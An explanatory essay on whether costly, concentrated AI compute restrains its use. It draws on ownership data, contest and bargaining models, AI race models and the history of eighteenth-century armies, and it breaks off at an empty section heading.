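# Does Concentrated Control of Expensive Computing Power Restrain Its Use, and Does Restraint Survive Wider Access?

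## What is the claim, and who controls the computing power?

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity to carry out calculations. People measure it in operations, chips or money, and modern AI needs a great deal of it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest AI machine known in March 2025, the Colossus system of Elon Musk's company xAI, held 200,000 specialised chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and needed as much electricity as 250,000 American homes. Very few organisations can afford such a machine.

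A hopeful view of war and of competition in AI is that if a powerful capability is expensive and has few owners, they will use it less, more slowly, or for fewer purposes than if everyone had it. The worry is that this restraint will end once the price falls and others get the same capability.

The two parts of this claim need separate evidence. The first is about how the present owners use their computing power. The second is about whether wider access would erode restraint, which assumes that the present owners are restrained. Erosion could mean that existing owners do more in response to new rivals, or that the newcomers don't hold back. A policy that addresses one of these may not address the other.

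### Compute, training and inference

Most AI runs on chips descended from graphics processors, which engineers first designed to draw images but which also suit the arithmetic of AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats computing power, or compute, as one of three technical inputs to an AI system, alongside data and algorithms. Developers use compute for training and inference. Training builds a model by working through a huge body of examples and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well. Inference runs the finished model each time somebody asks it a question or gives it a task.

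A single training run takes far more compute than a single inference. Sastry and colleagues point out that most AI compute still goes to inference, because so many people use the models. They estimated that running one copy of a trained model took perhaps a few dozen chips. So an actor who could not afford to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) might still afford to run one that somebody else had trained.

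Developers buy so much compute because more compute has reliably improved performance. Researchers describe this relationship with "scaling laws," in which a basic measure of a model's error falls as a power law in compute. Each further proportional improvement therefore requires multiplying the compute rather than adding a fixed amount. The compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010, according to figures used by Sastry and colleagues. The computation a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers made up the difference by spending more.

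### Price, holders and states

A high price, a small number of holders and state ownership can easily occur without one another, but discussions of "concentrated" or "expensive" compute tend to conflate them. Long-haul airliners cost well over $100 million each, yet scores of airlines own them. Conversely, the parameters of an unpublished AI model cost almost nothing to copy, but the developer remains the only holder because it keeps them on guarded servers. The most expensive government machines that Pilz and colleagues found, Frontier and El Capitan at two American national laboratories, cost about $600 million each, less than a tenth of the price of Colossus, which belongs to a private company.

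The differences matter because each condition would have to restrain use in its own way, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A high price restrains use through the buyer's budget, and this restraint weakens when the price falls or the buyer grows richer. A small number of holders might matter because few parties have to agree, or because a single refusal shuts everyone else out, and neither of these depends on the price. Under state ownership, the same people would decide whether to use compute and whether to fight.

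### What counts as restraint

Restraint here means less, slower or narrower use of a capability than would occur if it were cheap and open to all. It can concern scale (fewer or smaller systems), pace (the same systems later) or kind (some purposes ruled out, such as selecting human targets). Restraint is hard to measure because nobody can observe how the capability would have been used under those conditions. Fast growth can be consistent with restraint, since growth might have been faster with cheaper chips, and a programme may be small only because its owner had no use for a larger one.

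It also matters why an actor does less. Restraint is forced when the actor cannot afford or obtain the computing power to do more. University researchers can rent chips from cloud companies, but Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand, even briefly, can cost more than an academic budget allows, so researchers make do with smaller models. Even companies with budgets in the billions had to wait months or years for large chip orders in early 2024, Sastry and colleagues report, which is forced restraint in pace rather than in scale.

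Chosen restraint differs in that the actor could do more and decides not to. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for AI analysis of drone footage, after its employees protested. Google had plenty of compute but risked running short of willing engineers, and Sastry and colleagues cite the episode as a case where talent rather than hardware was the constraint.

Wider access should affect forced and chosen restraint differently. Forced restraint ends when the price of computing power falls, even if nobody changes their mind. An actor who chose restraint may continue it after the price falls, but newcomers with the same machines have not made that choice.

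### Why compute looks governable

Much of the modern interest in using compute to restrain AI goes back to an argument that Sastry and colleagues set out in February 2024. They asked which input to AI a government could control, and chose compute because of four properties.

Large-scale computing power is detectable because training and serving large models takes thousands of chips in buildings the size of several football fields, with matching power lines and cooling. Satellites can see most such sites. The paper acknowledges that an owner could put one underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding a data centre does not reveal which models run in it. Sites become easier to spot as they grow, but Pilz and colleagues expect the difficulty of finding enough power in one place to push companies towards training a single model across several sites, as Google and OpenAI have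 reportedly done already.

Computing power is excludable: whoever possesses a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Two users also cannot use the same computing time at once. Data and algorithms lack both features because anyone can copy them at almost no cost once they are published. The American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

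Computing power can be measured. An inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second and how quickly it moves data, whereas nobody has a good unit for the skill of a research team. But the amount of compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, because a better algorithm can get more capability from the same chips.

Finally, computing power comes from a very concentrated supply chain. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the American designer Nvidia's share of the market for AI chips at 80 to 95 per cent, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the most advanced processor fabrication at about 90 per cent. TSMC in turn depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a lower figure for Nvidia, just over 60 per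 cent of the world's AI compute. The two figures probably differ because they count different things. Google's chips, which it designs mainly for its own data centres, add to the world's compute without passing through the ordinary chip market. There is little disagreement about TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip, whoever designed it.

The four properties support the claim that an outside authority could make the owners of compute hold back, if it chose to and had the competence. None of this establishes that the owners do hold back. Control of compute would also probably miss specialised military AI, which may need little compute, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge.

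### Who holds it

Pilz and colleagues assembled the first broad public record of AI machines, covering about 500 of them from 2019 to early 2025. The computing performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, and their hardware cost rose 1.9-fold a year. The top machine in 2019, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had about 28,000 chips and cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. Colossus, the top machine six years later, cost 35 times as much. If these trends held, the leading machine of 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and the output of nine nuclear reactors. Pilz and colleagues think the money is available, but they doubt that anyone could find that much power at one location.

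The cost of competing at the top has therefore been rising steeply, even as any given level of AI capability gets cheaper. What counts as "expensive" changes over time, and the leaders can pull further ahead while others reach the level the leaders were at last year.

In March 2025, machines in the United States had about 75 per cent of the dataset's total performance, against 15 per cent for machines in China. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, and it assigns each machine to the country where it stands, which need not be the country of its owner or users. Later estimates for China vary with what they count. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research institute Epoch AI, tracks where chips end up after sale, and reports that the United States has received 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 and China about 10 per cent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners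 Explorer* (2026) counts chips by the nationality of the owning company and puts China's share at just over 5 per cent, less than that of any one of the largest American owners. That count leaves out smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes them, along with chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, and estimates a total equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as a yardstick. This would be around a sixth of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI gives for the whole world, if the two counts are comparable at all. The American lead holds across these estimates, but the size of China's share is uncertain, which matters a good deal for anyone who thinks a rival has too little compute to compete.

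A few companies own most of the world's AI compute, and their share grew during 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google is the largest owner, and Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts its holdings at around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022.

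The companies that use computing power can differ from those that own it, because owners rent their machines out. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most prominent AI developers, own very little of the hardware they run on. The estimates below of compute in use in December 2025 come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and details of who supplies the hardware come largely from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

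| Developer | Compute in use, in H100-equivalents (90% range) | Whose hardware |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | Mostly its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | Mainly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | Mostly its parent, Meta, with some rented |
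| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | Mostly its own |

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million, a little over a third of Stanford's world total. That fits Epoch AI's view that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier developers. Much of the rest is used for recommending videos, placing advertisements, or serving ordinary cloud customers. Some of its owners could switch it to other work if they had a strong enough reason.

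Renting makes it less clear who counts as a "holder" of computing power. Anthropic decides what its models do, but Amazon and Google own many of the machines, and either the developer or the owner might refuse a use. A developer that rents can also lose its lease. But renting lets a newcomer reach the frontier without first raising the money to build a cluster, so more actors can use compute at scale than own it.

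The large owners' budgets show little sign that high cost is slowing them down. The same five companies made $230 billion in capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Over the first nine months of the year, their spending came to 2.3 per cent of American GDP, a larger share than the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme took. Not all of the money goes to AI, and not all of it stays in the United States. The renters are also spending more. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts that company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the same quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

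On this evidence, the price has excluded most of the world without visibly slowing the few who can pay. The one sign of strain is financial. Understanding AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now spend more on capital goods than their operations bring in, so they have to raise the difference from outside. If investors stopped providing that money, even the largest companies could be forced into restraint while still wanting to expand.

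### Do states hold it?

Private companies own most computing power, though arguments about arms races usually treat states as the owners of the weapons. In the dataset of Pilz and colleagues, companies' share of computing performance rose from under 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to about 15. The real shift may be larger, since governments publish more about their machines than companies do. El Capitan, the largest public system, had 22 per cent of the performance of the privately owned Colossus. The Chinese category in Epoch AI's ownership data refers to companies based in China, and does not mean that the Chinese government owns the chips.

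Governments also have some control over computing power they don't own. The five largest owners, which hold 71 per cent of the world's compute, all have their headquarters in the United States, so one government has legal authority over all of them. Washington has used that authority to decide which countries may buy advanced chips. In October 2023 it also ordered companies to report very large training runs and computing clusters, a requirement that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Public bodies can also rent private machines, so a defence ministry that owns few chips may still have enough compute.

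When national laboratories ran the leading computing systems, officials knew what the systems were for. Now, as Pilz and colleagues observe, governments increasingly lack data on the AI infrastructure in their own countries. A state can order a company to start or stop using compute for a particular purpose, but it first has to know that the compute exists and how it is being used.

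## Should a high price or a small number of holders make rivals hold back?

The companies that own most of the world's compute keep spending more on it, but this doesn't rule out that a high price makes rivals hold back, because they might have spent even more at a lower price. A formal model can help because it lets the analyst change the price or the number of rivals while keeping everything else the same. Economists and political scientists developed most of the relevant models to study lobbying, lawsuits and wars, so applying them to compute takes some care.

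### Spending to win a prize

The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the standard model of a contest in 1980. Corchón's *The theory of contests* surveys the many models derived from it and applies them to election advertising, legal battles, armies and patents. Suppose n equal rivals want a prize worth V to each, and each buys compute at a price of c per unit, with no refund for losers. A rival's chance of winning equals its share of all the compute bought, so a rival with 30 units out of 100 has a 30 per cent chance of winning.

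Each extra unit of compute raises a rival's chance of winning by less than the one before, so each rival buys until one more unit would add exactly c to its expected winnings. For a rival holding x of the X total units, this happens when V(X − x)/X² = c. Equal rivals buy the same amount, so X = nx, and each buys (n − 1)V/(n²c) units and spends (n − 1)V/n². This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no rival could do better by changing its own purchase while the others kept theirs the same.

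With a prize of 100, the formulas give these results:

| Number of rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Each one's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

A single owner with no rivals would spend almost nothing, since a token purchase would win the prize. With one rival, that owner would spend 25, and with each additional rival it would spend less. Total spending, however, would keep rising towards the full value of the prize. Having few holders therefore limits total spending, but each holder spends the most when it has exactly one rival.

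The price c does not appear in the formula for spending. If it doubles from 1 to 2, two rivals each buy 12.5 units of compute instead of 25, but they still spend 25 each and still have even chances of winning. A high price therefore limits how much compute rivals buy, but not how much money or determination they put into winning. Halving the amount of compute helps if the danger grows with the absolute amount, for example because more compute can guide more drones, but it doesn't help if the danger comes from the rivals' eagerness to beat each other.

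In a Tullock contest, cheaper chips would not by themselves lead rivals to spend more money, but a larger prize would. The growth of AI budgets is at least consistent with this. If the model is roughly right, AI companies are spending more because they think there is more to win or because they face more competitors, and a moderate rise in chip prices would not change how much they spend.

This result holds whenever only relative amounts of compute matter and everyone pays the same price. It can fail when a rival needs an absolute lead. Corchón also describes contests in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between two rivals' efforts, so a lead of ten units helps equally at any scale. In the simplest of these, neither rival buys anything if the price is high enough, because an extra unit costs more than the improvement in the odds is worth. Corchón regards such contests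 as problematic because the odds change if one measures effort in cents rather than dollars. But compute has natural units, and a military task may need a fixed margin of it. The effect of a high price therefore depends a good deal on whether an AI race rewards a proportional lead in compute or an absolute one.

### Entry costs, budgets and unequal prices

An entry cost, the outlay an actor must make before it can compete at all, works differently from a high price per unit. Each of n equal rivals for a prize V expects to gain V/n² from the contest, so a rival enters only if V/n² is at least as large as the entry cost F. With a prize of 100, an entry cost of 25 admits two rivals and an entry cost of 4 admits five. When the entry cost falls from 25 to 4, total spending in the contest rises from 50 to 80. The newcomers account for this entire loss of restraint, since the two original rivals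 each cut their spending from 25 to 16.

A high entry cost saves less than it appears to, because rivals also spend money to enter. Two rivals who each pay 25 to enter and 25 to compete spend 100 in total, as do five who each pay 4 to enter and 16 to compete. The totals match because the last entrant breaks even in both cases. They can differ when it doesn't. With an entry cost of 12, for example, only two rivals enter, and they spend 74 in total. Still, a high entry cost can shift a lot of spending from competing to entering. In AI, much of the entry cost is itself spending on compute, so it would be strange to count buying a training cluster as restraint.

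So far the rivals have all been equal and able to pay. Suppose instead that one of two rivals can raise only 9, all of which it spends. The richer rival then does best by spending 21 rather than 25, since a weak opponent is cheaper to beat, and total spending falls from 50 to 30. If the poorer rival's budget grows to 16, the richer one responds by spending 24. In this case, limiting one rival's budget makes the other hold back too, and better access for the poorer rival pushes the incumbent to do more, unlike the entry of additional equal rivals.

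Unequal prices also reduce spending. If one rival pays 1 per unit and the other pays 3, each spends 18.75, for a total of 37.5. The favoured rival gets three times as much compute for its money and wins three times out of four. The disadvantaged rival gains less from each extra dollar, and the favoured one can spend less and still stay ahead. A high enough price can keep a rival out even when there is no entry cost. Against two incumbents who pay 1 per unit, a third party that must pay 2 or more would buy nothing. But the model lets a disadvantaged rival respond only by changing how much it spends, not by smuggling chips, finding a better algorithm or attacking.

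Spending also depends on how strongly compute affects the odds. Corchón's more general formula for the odds raises each rival's purchase to a power, and the exponent measures how much extra compute helps. With an exponent of one-half, a rival that buys four times as much as another is only twice as likely to win, and in equilibrium everyone spends half as much as they would with an exponent of 1. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* describes the other extreme, where the exponent is infinite and the largest buyer always wins, as in an auction where the losers also pay their bids. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) found in *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2* that when the exponent is above 2, rivals randomise their spending so that others can't predict it, and on average they don't spend more in total than the prize is worth.

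Real people often do worse than that. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites surveys of laboratory experiments in which players regularly spend more than the equilibrium amount. Overconfidence is one possible explanation, although *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) shows that its effect depends on the number of players and how overconfident they are. Suppose every rival in the example above wrongly believes that its own compute counts double. Under the paper's definition of overconfidence, two such rivals spend about 22 each instead of 25, because each thinks it is comfortably ahead. Five such rivals also spend about 22 each, but this is up from 16, because each now believes it has a one-in-three chance of winning rather than one in five. Together, the five spend 111 to win a prize of 100. Overconfidence is fairly common among people who found AI companies, so a larger field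 is worrying for a reason the basic model leaves out.

### When rivals can settle instead

In a Tullock contest, rivals spend and one of them wins, with no chance to negotiate. Governments in a dispute can make a deal, and Fearon (1995) asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why they sometimes fight instead. Both sides lose something by fighting, so both would have been better off agreeing beforehand to the war's likely result.

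Suppose that states A and B are in dispute over a territory worth 1, and that A would win a war with probability p = 0.6. Fighting would leave A worse off by a = 0.10 and B by b = 0.15, whoever wins. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.10 = 0.50 to A, which will prefer any settlement that gives it more than half of the territory. War is worth 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25 to B, which will prefer any settlement that leaves it more than a quarter. Both sides would therefore rather settle than fight if A gets between 0.50 and 0.75. In general, both prefer a settlement if A's share is between p − a and p + b. If a and b are only 0.01 each, that range narrows to between 0.59 and 0.61.

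A peaceful settlement exists in both cases, but a higher cost of fighting leaves more room for the two sides to misjudge their chances. Suppose A puts its chance of victory at 0.7 while B puts A's chance at 0.5. With the higher costs, A will still accept anything above 0.60 and B will still concede anything below 0.65, so they can reach a deal. With costs of 0.01, A wants at least 0.69 and B will concede at most 0.51, so they can't. In general, a deal is possible as long as A's estimate exceeds B's by less than the combined cost of war.

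In Fearon's example of excessive optimism, two parties are dividing $100, and war would cost each of them $20. If both are certain of victory, each demands at least $80. Fearon argues that rational leaders may fail to correct this mistake by sharing what they know because they have reasons to lie. A state that exaggerates its strength may get a better deal. AI seems likely to make this problem worse. A government can count a rival's chips, but it is much harder to find out how well the rival's models would perform in a war, and a government that revealed the details might give away its advantage.

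Fearon assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that leaders don't enjoy gambling with their states, and that the parties can divide the stakes or compensate each other. He thinks these assumptions are usually reasonable. His assumption that each state acts as a single decision-maker and bears the losses from its own wars is more doubtful here. He sets aside leaders who get the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, although he considers such cases very important in practice. Private ownership of compute further separates the decision to fight from the losses, because the company that paid for a data centre doesn't decide whether to fight.

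Settlements can also fail because one side cannot trust the other to keep them. Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power are especially likely to make bargaining fail this way. A state that expects to fall behind in AI might therefore consider a preventive attack.

The costs in Fearon's model are also relative to the stakes. A war that destroys $100 billion is very costly compared with the value of a fishing ground, but not compared with lasting dominance of the world economy. If governments come to believe that leadership in AI is enormously valuable, the range of settlements shrinks even if the dollar cost of fighting stays the same.

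### Costly arms are not the same as costly wars

Most of the expense of compute comes before any fighting, so its high price doesn't necessarily deter war by making war more expensive. A government that has bought a cluster of chips has spent that money whether or not it goes to war. The purchase may change p, the chance of victory, but it doesn't belong in a or b, which include only what the war itself uses up or destroys. A state that replaced soldiers with machines might spend more on arming but lose fewer lives in fighting. In Fearon's terms, the smaller loss of life would narrow the range of settlements.

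Expensive arming can even be a reason to fight. Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, calls his version of this argument "Costly Peace". In the example above, war costs 0.25 and leaves A and B with a combined 0.75. Now suppose both must keep arming to preserve the peace, and this consumes 0.30 over time. Peace then leaves only 0.70 to divide, too little to give A the 0.50 and B the 0.25 that they expect from war. If war would end the need to arm, they fight, even with perfect information and no coming shift in power. Fearon (2008), in *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies*, reaches a related result for autocracies. Because they can gain from conquering each other, they must arm for deterrence, and this may cost more than fighting.

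Coe applies the argument to the Iraq War of 2003. After the Gulf War of 1990–91, the United States contained Iraq with sanctions, inspections, no-fly zones and troops stationed nearby. This made it harder for Saddam Hussein to get nuclear weapons, but it had to continue year after year. In Coe's account, war came when American leaders decided that containment would cost more than an invasion. The case is more useful for illustrating how the mechanism could work than for testing it, because Coe built the model to fit this conflict. It also shows that the decision depends on the cost leaders expect. Coe remarks that many more people would favour tolerating Iraq's programme now that they have seen what the war cost.

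Coe accepts that if arming is so wasteful, the two sides should agree to stop, but they don't because neither can trust or verify the other's promise. Costly peace therefore depends on the same problems of trust and information that Fearon identified. Coe adds that these problems can lead to either an arms race or a war, and that the relative cost of the two affects which occurs. More expensive compute would raise the cost of the arms race, provided that rivals feel they must keep buying compute.

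In *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, Jackson and Morelli (2009) combine arming and fighting in one model. In each period, two countries decide at the same time how much of their resources to spend on arms. They then see each other's choices and decide whether to go to war. They cannot sign a binding peace unless an outside opportunity arises.

In an example from Jackson and Morelli's 2007 working paper of the same title, which uses Tullock's rule for who wins, two equal countries value next year half as much as this year. The winner of a war gains half of the loser's future output, and the loser keeps nothing. If war costs each country more than half a year's resources, they can live in permanent peace without any arms. If it costs less than an eighth of a year's resources, they may each put three-eighths of their resources into arms and fight at once, because even an evenly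 matched war costs less than paying for those arms every year. Between these levels, war may break out in any year, but peace can last a long time first.

In the middle range, Jackson and Morelli find three kinds of behaviour. Doves arm lightly and are sometimes attacked. Hawks arm heavily and attack doves. Deterrents arm just enough that hawks leave them alone. Making arms cheaper or more effective can then reduce the chance of war. If hawks' weapons become cheaper, attacking doves becomes more attractive, and every country would become a hawk if doves stayed as common as before. The new equilibrium therefore has fewer doves, fewer hawks and more deterrents. This is nearly the opposite of the view that high prices keep the peace. Cheap weapons aren't necessarily good overall, though, because countries may spend more on arms, and a change in the price of deterrent weapons specifically has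 no clear effect on the frequency of war.

The results depend heavily on timing. Jackson and Morelli contrast their model with an earlier one by Robert Powell, in which countries take turns adjusting their forces, so each can respond to the other, and the result is a lasting stalemate instead of war. Compute may fall somewhere between the two models. Large data centres take time to build and most are visible by satellite, so a rival often has a chance to respond, but a software improvement that makes existing chips more useful could appear without warning.

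### How many parties can act alone

Concentration may also produce restraint, regardless of budgets or the cost of war, because it leaves fewer parties who might act alone. Some actions, such as publishing a dangerous model's parameters or sending out a weapon that selects its own targets, need only one willing party. Suppose each holder of the necessary compute has a 1 per cent chance of doing something of this kind that all the others would refuse to do. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of N holders does it is 1 − 0.99^N, or about 3 per cent for three holders, 5 per cent for five and 63 per cent for a hundred.

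Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that the problem arises even when everyone means well. In their model, each actor wants to take a step only if it would benefit the world, but can only estimate its value and sometimes gets this wrong. The step is taken if even the most optimistic actor alone judges it beneficial. Suppose the step is harmful, with a true value one standard deviation of the estimation error below zero. A single actor would mistakenly go ahead about 16 per cent of the time, but with four actors the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 per cent.

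One of their historical examples is the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew it, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced it together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy did more harm than publication would. The secret came out because a new party gained the ability to reveal it and judged differently, even though the governments were as restrained as before.

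The figure of 63 per cent assumes that the companies decide independently, which is a strong assumption. If a hundred companies rely on the same safety research, employ people with similar training and face the same regulator, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the chance that at least one of them acts will be much closer to 1 per cent. Newcomers could also be less careful than the present owners, in which case even a few would add more risk than the formula implies.

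Well-meaning actors can also correct for the problem. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that an actor estimate an initiative's likely value on the assumption that everyone else has considered it and declined. In one version of their model, two actors do best if each goes ahead only when its estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation. Each actor should therefore show more restraint as access widens. But the actors must care about the common good and know roughly how many others face the same choice. A company that expects to profit from a harmful product has no such reason to raise its threshold.

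*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, disputes that unilateral action is usually bad. It points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. The arithmetic shows how the chance of somebody acting grows with the number of actors, but the harm from acting was an assumption of the example.

The same reasoning works in reverse when each party can block an action instead of taking it. Suppose that a military project needs the consent of five companies, such as a chip designer, a manufacturer and a cloud provider, and that each independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 41 per cent. If the project instead needs only one of five competing cloud providers, all five must refuse to stop it, and the chance of that is one in 100,000. Adding a supplier therefore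 makes the project easier to block if it needs every supplier, but harder to block if it can use any of them. The AI supply chain contains both kinds of supplier, since several competing cloud companies all depend on chips from TSMC.

### Cutting corners to finish first

Restraint may also mean taking more care. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winning team's AI then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the team's safety level. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as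 bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1. Adding teams lowers the safety level each team chooses. A team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, so it has less to fear from causing a disaster after winning and more to gain from improving its odds.

The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster for a hostile race and a milder one. In the hostile race, enmity and μ are both 1, so a team can make up for a large gap in capability by cutting corners. In the milder race, enmity is 0.5 and μ is 6, so capability usually decides who wins.

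| What teams know | Hostile race, 2 teams | Hostile race, 5 teams | Milder race, 2 teams | Milder race, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but in the milder race, when teams know only their own capability, five are safer than two. Only weak teams take large risks there, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. The table also shows that knowing more about one another's capabilities can increase the danger. A leader that can see a competitor close behind gains a reason to cut corners. This complicates the case for monitoring compute, because a public count of everyone's chips might encourage racing while making agreements easier to check.

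The differences between the two races are larger than the differences between two and five teams. Lowering enmity or making corner-cutting less useful would help more here than removing a few competitors. Expensive compute might make corner-cutting less useful, because if the team with the most compute wins regardless of how careful it is, nobody gains much by skipping safety tests. But teams in the model cannot buy capability. If they could, the Tullock contest suggests they would spend heavily on it, and companies short of money for compute might spend less on safety.

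The model also treats every team as equally hostile to every other and considers only the equilibrium, so teams have no chance to slow down together along the way. Armstrong and colleagues note both simplifications and suggest that merging teams, sharing technology or agreeing on common aims could make a race with the same number of participants safer.

### Can more holders deter one another?

A common reply is that a capability is most dangerous when only one party has it, because that party can use it without fear of retaliation. Once a second party has it, using it becomes risky. Nuclear-armed states are the usual example. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, use the term "critical deterrence" for the broader idea that military spending may prevent conflict by raising its expected cost.

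Suppose, in Fearon's model, that A could attack B at a cost to itself of only 0.01, and that B then acquires the means to retaliate, which raises A's cost to 0.20. If A's chance of victory stays at 0.6, the lowest share it will accept in a settlement falls from 0.59 to 0.40. B is safer and has a stronger bargaining position. In Jackson and Morelli's model, deterrent countries similarly arm enough to make an attack unprofitable. In both models, wider access brings more weapons but less use of them, so whether restraint has survived depends on whether it means having fewer weapons or using them less.

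*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* shows that adding weapons can make peace less secure. More weapons always improve deterrence when both sides know the whole situation and can coordinate easily. But when they assess the situation differently, each may want to strike first for fear that the other is about to. Adding weapons can then make peace either more or less secure, depending on how many there already are. This second case is probably more relevant to AI, because AI capabilities are hard to observe and change quickly.

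Deterrence also covers only some of the actions that matter. The victim must know who attacked and be able to hit back, so deterrence is more plausible for an invasion than for an anonymous cyberattack, and it doesn't protect people whose own government uses AI to watch them. The threat of retaliation also can't prevent an accident in a race to build a powerful system, because nobody intends an accident. And the models of deterrence above have only two sides. Two holders form a single pair that has to remain stable, while five form ten pairs and a hundred form 4,950. So even if a second holder makes the first more careful, adding a hundredth may not make the others more careful.

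## Did costly armies and fleets keep wars limited?

In the contest model, a high price reduces how much rivals buy but not their determination to win. The professional armies of eighteenth-century Europe and the battleships of the early twentieth century offer two rough tests of this. Both were very expensive, states owned nearly all of them, and observers thought their cost made governments or commanders careful. The tests are rough because alliances, geography and politics also affected how states fought.

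### Armies that kings could not replace

The classic account comes from *On War* (1832) by Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought against Napoleon. He wrote that over several centuries rulers had let their subjects pay money in place of the military service they owed, and had used the money to hire troops. By the late seventeenth century, in his account, a state's military strength depended on its treasury, and most of its people had no direct part in its wars.

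He thought this limited war in two ways. First, each government knew roughly how much money, credit and manpower its enemy had, and that the enemy could not add much once war began. So a king was fairly safe from total conquest and had no need to attempt anything so extreme himself. Second, he could not raise a new army if he lost the one he had, so his generals used "the costly instrument" only when they saw a clear advantage. A campaign usually consisted of one siege, or two in an active year, followed by a winter break. The aim was to take a fortress or a province to use in peace negotiations.

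Clausewitz thought the balance of power also limited wars. Even commanders as good as Frederick the Great made only moderate gains, he argued, because other states would combine against any state that grew too fast. But Louis XIV of France, who had the largest and richest army in Europe and had largely stopped worrying about his neighbours' hostility, still fought in the usual way. Clausewitz's explanation was that Louis's army was of the same kind as everyone else's. The same chapter describes medieval kings who fought short, limited wars with feudal levies, whose service was partly a legal duty and lasted only a short time, so wars could be limited without expensive armies.

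### What the mass levy changed

In August 1793, with France facing invasion, its revolutionary government decreed the *levée en masse*, or mass levy, which placed the whole population at the service of the war and called up unmarried men aged 18 to 25. Caiani, in *Levée en Masse*, reports that the government wanted an army of 750,000 and got roughly 600,000. The official rolls reached about 1.1 million in September 1794, but they included the sick, prisoners and deserters. Perhaps 800,000 men were fit for service.

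These numbers were unprecedented, but they exceeded earlier armies by less than the usual story implies. Louis XIV had more than 400,000 men on paper in 1693 and about 320,000 in reality, a total that no European state exceeded for the next hundred years (Rowlands 2010, *General introduction*). The mass levy therefore produced an army about twice as large as the one the royal treasury had supported a century earlier, or two and a half times as large on the higher estimate. France's population had also grown by perhaps two-fifths in the meantime.

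Prussia is better evidence that the treasury was never a fixed limit. By Clausewitz's account, in 1813 it had no money or credit and had lost half its population, yet it fielded an army twice as large as in 1806, because it now drew on its people directly instead of hiring soldiers. Governments could demand more from their citizens in 1793 than a few years before, but muskets were no cheaper, so George Orwell's later rule about expensive weapons and concentrated power does not explain the change.

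Restraint also broke down first among the existing military powers. France was already one of the strongest states in Europe when it introduced the mass levy, and Austria, Russia and Prussia had all adopted versions of it by 1813. Clausewitz thought the old limits had rested partly on people not realising what was possible, which makes the earlier restraint hard to classify as simply forced or chosen. He also thought that such limits, "when once thrown down, are not easily built up again". He did not expect every later war to be fought with a nation's whole strength, but governments now knew this was possible.

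### How limited were the earlier wars?

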